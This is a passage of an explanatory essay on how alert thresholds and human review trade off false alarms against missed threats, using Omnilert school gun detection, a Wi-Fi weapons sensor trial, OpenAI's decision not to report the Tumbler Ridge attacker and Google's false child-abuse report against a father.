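Omnilert's reviewers discarded 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. So about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district, and the inspector general's other figure implies that fewer than four of those required telling the police.

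This many false alarms are acceptable if a person only has to look at a picture, as with the rare video clips in an earlier section. Sending armed officers to all 400 alerts would make sense only if ignoring a warranted alert were at least 99 times as bad as a needless armed response. Even then, it would be better to spend two minutes looking at the pictures first.

The best threshold for the software therefore depends on how often reviewers let false alarms through. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a needless armed response does 5,000 and missing a real gun does 500,000. Suppose also that reviewers never reject an alarm caused by a real gun.

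| False alarms that reach armed police | Average cost of a false alarm | Flag an object if the chance of a gun is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 51 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 10 | 501 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 5,001 | 1 in 100 |

If one false alarm in 1,000 gets past the reviewers, armed responses account for five-sixths of the average harm from a false alarm. If one in ten gets past them, the software should flag an object only when the chance that it is a gun is 500 times higher than it would need to be with perfect reviewers. An engineer who sets a sensitive threshold because "a person checks every alert" is relying on the reviewers' failure rate, which somebody needs to measure.

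Baltimore County's filter seems to have worked nearly all the time. Staff received thousands of alerts in two years, and Kenwood is the only case known to have reached the police after a cancellation. If there were at least 2,000 alerts, the known failure rate is at most one in 2,000. But at that volume, even this rate produces an armed stop every couple of years, and each additional person who receives the alerts could call the police after reviewers have cancelled one.

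Raising the software's threshold would have been a poor remedy, because the software would also have missed more guns. It is better to make sure a cancelled alert can't reach the police. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* proposes safeguards including logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. The Kenwood officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like a witness's report.

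Checks also take time, and in a real attack a two-minute delay could lead to more deaths. Maryland is now studying how schools can detect weapons and report them quickly to the police. To avoid the delay, police could send officers while staff review the image and recall them if it is harmless, but this works only if the recall reaches the officers. At Kenwood the cancellation came 11 minutes before the principal's call, so waiting for it would not have delayed the call.

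The state's study may not help parents judge their own school. Its published reports will leave out details of individual schools and school systems because state law protects that information, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). Keeping camera locations secret makes sense, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many false alarms a district had last year.

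### When someone other than the police responds

Charles County, another Maryland district, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. He usually sends the principal a picture, asks who the student is and contacts the parents if, say, the child was playing with a toy weapon, so a mistake at that stage leads to an awkward phone call.

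Stoddard reported no false positives in his district, but he also described calling parents about toys, so he may not count an alert for a toy gun as false. Baltimore County noted that it is much larger, so it has more chances for something to go wrong. A small team could miss a real alert if nobody on it is looking, so a district that cuts the number of recipients needs someone on duty whenever the cameras are on.

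Mistakes did even less harm in a trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, which tested CurvePoint's Wi-AI. The system uses small sensors near the entrances, rather than cameras, to measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. It often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

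The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." By November 2026 the school had switched the system off and was due a refund. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

Even 95% accuracy would probably have been too low. If it meant that the system wrongly flagged 5% of unarmed people, a school with 2,000 students would have 100 false alarms every morning. Staff would either search 100 bags or learn to ignore the alarm, and they might then ignore a real one. But Hempfield's trial served its purpose, which was to find out how often the detector was wrong before anyone depended on it. There are no reports that any of the trial's false alarms brought armed officers.

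The school went back to relying on OpenGate, a walk-through weapons detector. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district is spending $121,000 of federal grant money to install OpenGate detectors in all five elementary schools as well.

### How many real guns?

Supporters of these systems can point to some successes. Carder (2026) says in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that an AI system in one district identified six real firearms. Baltimore County and the police said in a joint statement that Omnilert had "helped prevent bad outcomes" in some cases, but they didn't say how many or what happened.

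Finding six guns is a serious result if staff would otherwise have missed them. Judging the detector also requires knowing how many false alarms it raised, how many guns it missed and what people did about each alert. No published source seems to give both the number of real guns found and the total number of alerts for the same district. In Baltimore County, the share of alerts that required telling the police is public, but apparently not how many of those alerts turned out to be guns.

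Omnilert's software has also missed a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's software, and a student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the software had failed to identify the handgun before the shooting. According to Gadget Review's *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student*, Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, replied that the weapon wasn't visible from the camera's position.

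If Fraser is right, no threshold would have helped, because a camera gives no information about a gun it can't see. The lawsuit argues that the company should have explained this kind of limit to schools. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes the claim that Omnilert's website used to say the system "saves lives", and that the company added warnings about false alerts after the shooting. A district that overestimates recall may accept more false alarms than the system's actual protection justifies.

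### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

A chatbot company sees only what a user types, and the user may be thousands of miles away. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account the previous June. Automated monitoring had flagged conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided not to.

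OpenAI confirmed the ban and said that the account had not met its standard for contacting police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It defended this high bar by saying that too many referrals would invade people's privacy and that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families. These are real harms to people outside the company. A reputation for reporting customers to the police might also have cost OpenAI business, though nothing in its statements suggests that this influenced the decision.

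In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, at the end of February, OpenAI said it had relaxed the rule so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before the company would consider a referral. It promised a direct contact for Canadian police, and said that under the new rule it would have reported the account it banned in June. OpenAI also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which it found only after the shooting. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

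The old rule was particularly bad at catching this kind of attack because it required an imminent threat. The ban came eight months before the shooting, and someone who is still fantasising or planning may have no date in mind. A ban did little harm to an innocent user, so it made sense to set a lower threshold for bans than for referrals. But a guilty user could get around a ban by opening another account.

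It is much less certain that a report would have saved anyone. Suppose that one in 1,000 people whose accounts meet the looser rule would go on to kill eight people, and that a referral has a 10% chance of preventing it. The company would save one life for about every 1,250 referrals. Most people would surely accept that if a referral means an officer quietly checks police records. But 1,250 visits by armed officers to people who were mostly writing stories or venting could do more harm than they prevent.

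The police may also have information that would change the assessment of risk. Canadian police said they had been to the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. OpenAI could not have known this. A company that sees only the messages might reasonably judge the risk to be smaller than police would if they saw the messages and knew this history. This is a good argument for setting a low threshold for sharing information with a specialist police team and a much higher one for sending officers to someone's home.

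### The father whose photographs Google reported

Companies report suspected images of child abuse far more readily. In *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described the case of Mark, a San Francisco father whose surname the paper withheld. In February 2021 his young son had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, so Mark took some with his phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

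Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. Companies find most known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, but these photographs were new, so Google used a classifier that looks for abuse in uncatalogued images. The classifier flagged them, and a human reviewer agreed. Like Omnilert's reviewers, this person worked from the same picture as the software, and neither had access to the nurse's request.

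Google reported Mark to the national clearinghouse for such cases, and San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, location history and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his Google phone number. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had a similar experience.

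Google disabled over 270,000 accounts for child abuse material in 2021. If only one in 1,000 of those decisions was wrong, about 270 accounts were disabled by mistake, but nobody outside the company can check the real rate. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained figures on the outcomes of 4,192 referrals that Irish police received from the American clearinghouse in 2020. About 20% contained child abuse material and 11% were outright false positives. The police kept the personal details of people they had cleared.

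More recent figures from Germany are less extreme but cover far more cases. In 2024 its federal police received 205,728 reports from the clearinghouse, and about 99,000 of them, or 48%, described nothing criminal under German law. This share is not the software's error rate, because the reports include fingerprint matches and user complaints as well as classifiers' guesses, and some may have concerned material that is illegal elsewhere. Still, companies passed many people's details to the police for something that was not an offence in their country.

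A high rate of mistakes may be worth accepting here, since a correct report can rescue a child. Mark's case also suggests that a false report doesn't have to ruin someone if the police investigate quietly. Nobody arrested him or took his son away, and Google caused the lasting damage.

### What each side stands to lose

These operators share little except that a mistake usually costs someone else more than it costs them.

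| Operator | Its own loss from a miss | Its own loss from a false alarm | Others' loss from a miss | Others' loss from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district and Omnilert | Lawsuits, public anger, lost contracts | Staff time, sometimes a lawsuit | Students' lives | An armed stop, and a small risk of death |
| OpenAI | Little unless it becomes public, then lawsuits and new laws | Staff time, perhaps some customers | Lives | Loss of privacy, a police visit |
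| Google | Bad publicity, and fines if it knowingly fails to report | One customer | Continued abuse of a child | A criminal investigation, loss of an account |

American law gives companies stronger reasons to report child abuse images than to report customers who seem violent. Companies must report apparent child abuse images once they know of them. They face large fines for knowingly failing to, and have broad protection against lawsuits over the reports they make. A cautious company will therefore report almost anything doubtful. Federal law permits a company to share messages in an emergency but imposes no similar duty to report a customer who seems violent, so before Tumbler Ridge, staying silent carried little legal risk. These legal differences could lead two companies that care equally about the public to choose very different thresholds.

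Omnilert now faces lawsuits over both kinds of error, one over a gun it missed in Nashville and one over a false alarm in Maryland. That gives it more reason to take both seriously than a company that can be sued for only one. But lawsuits cover only the harm to people who find a lawyer. Mark, for example, considered suing Google but decided it would cost too much.

Some of the harm also has nothing to do with the threshold. Once the police had cleared Mark, Google could have restored his account with almost no downside and without becoming more likely to miss an abuser.
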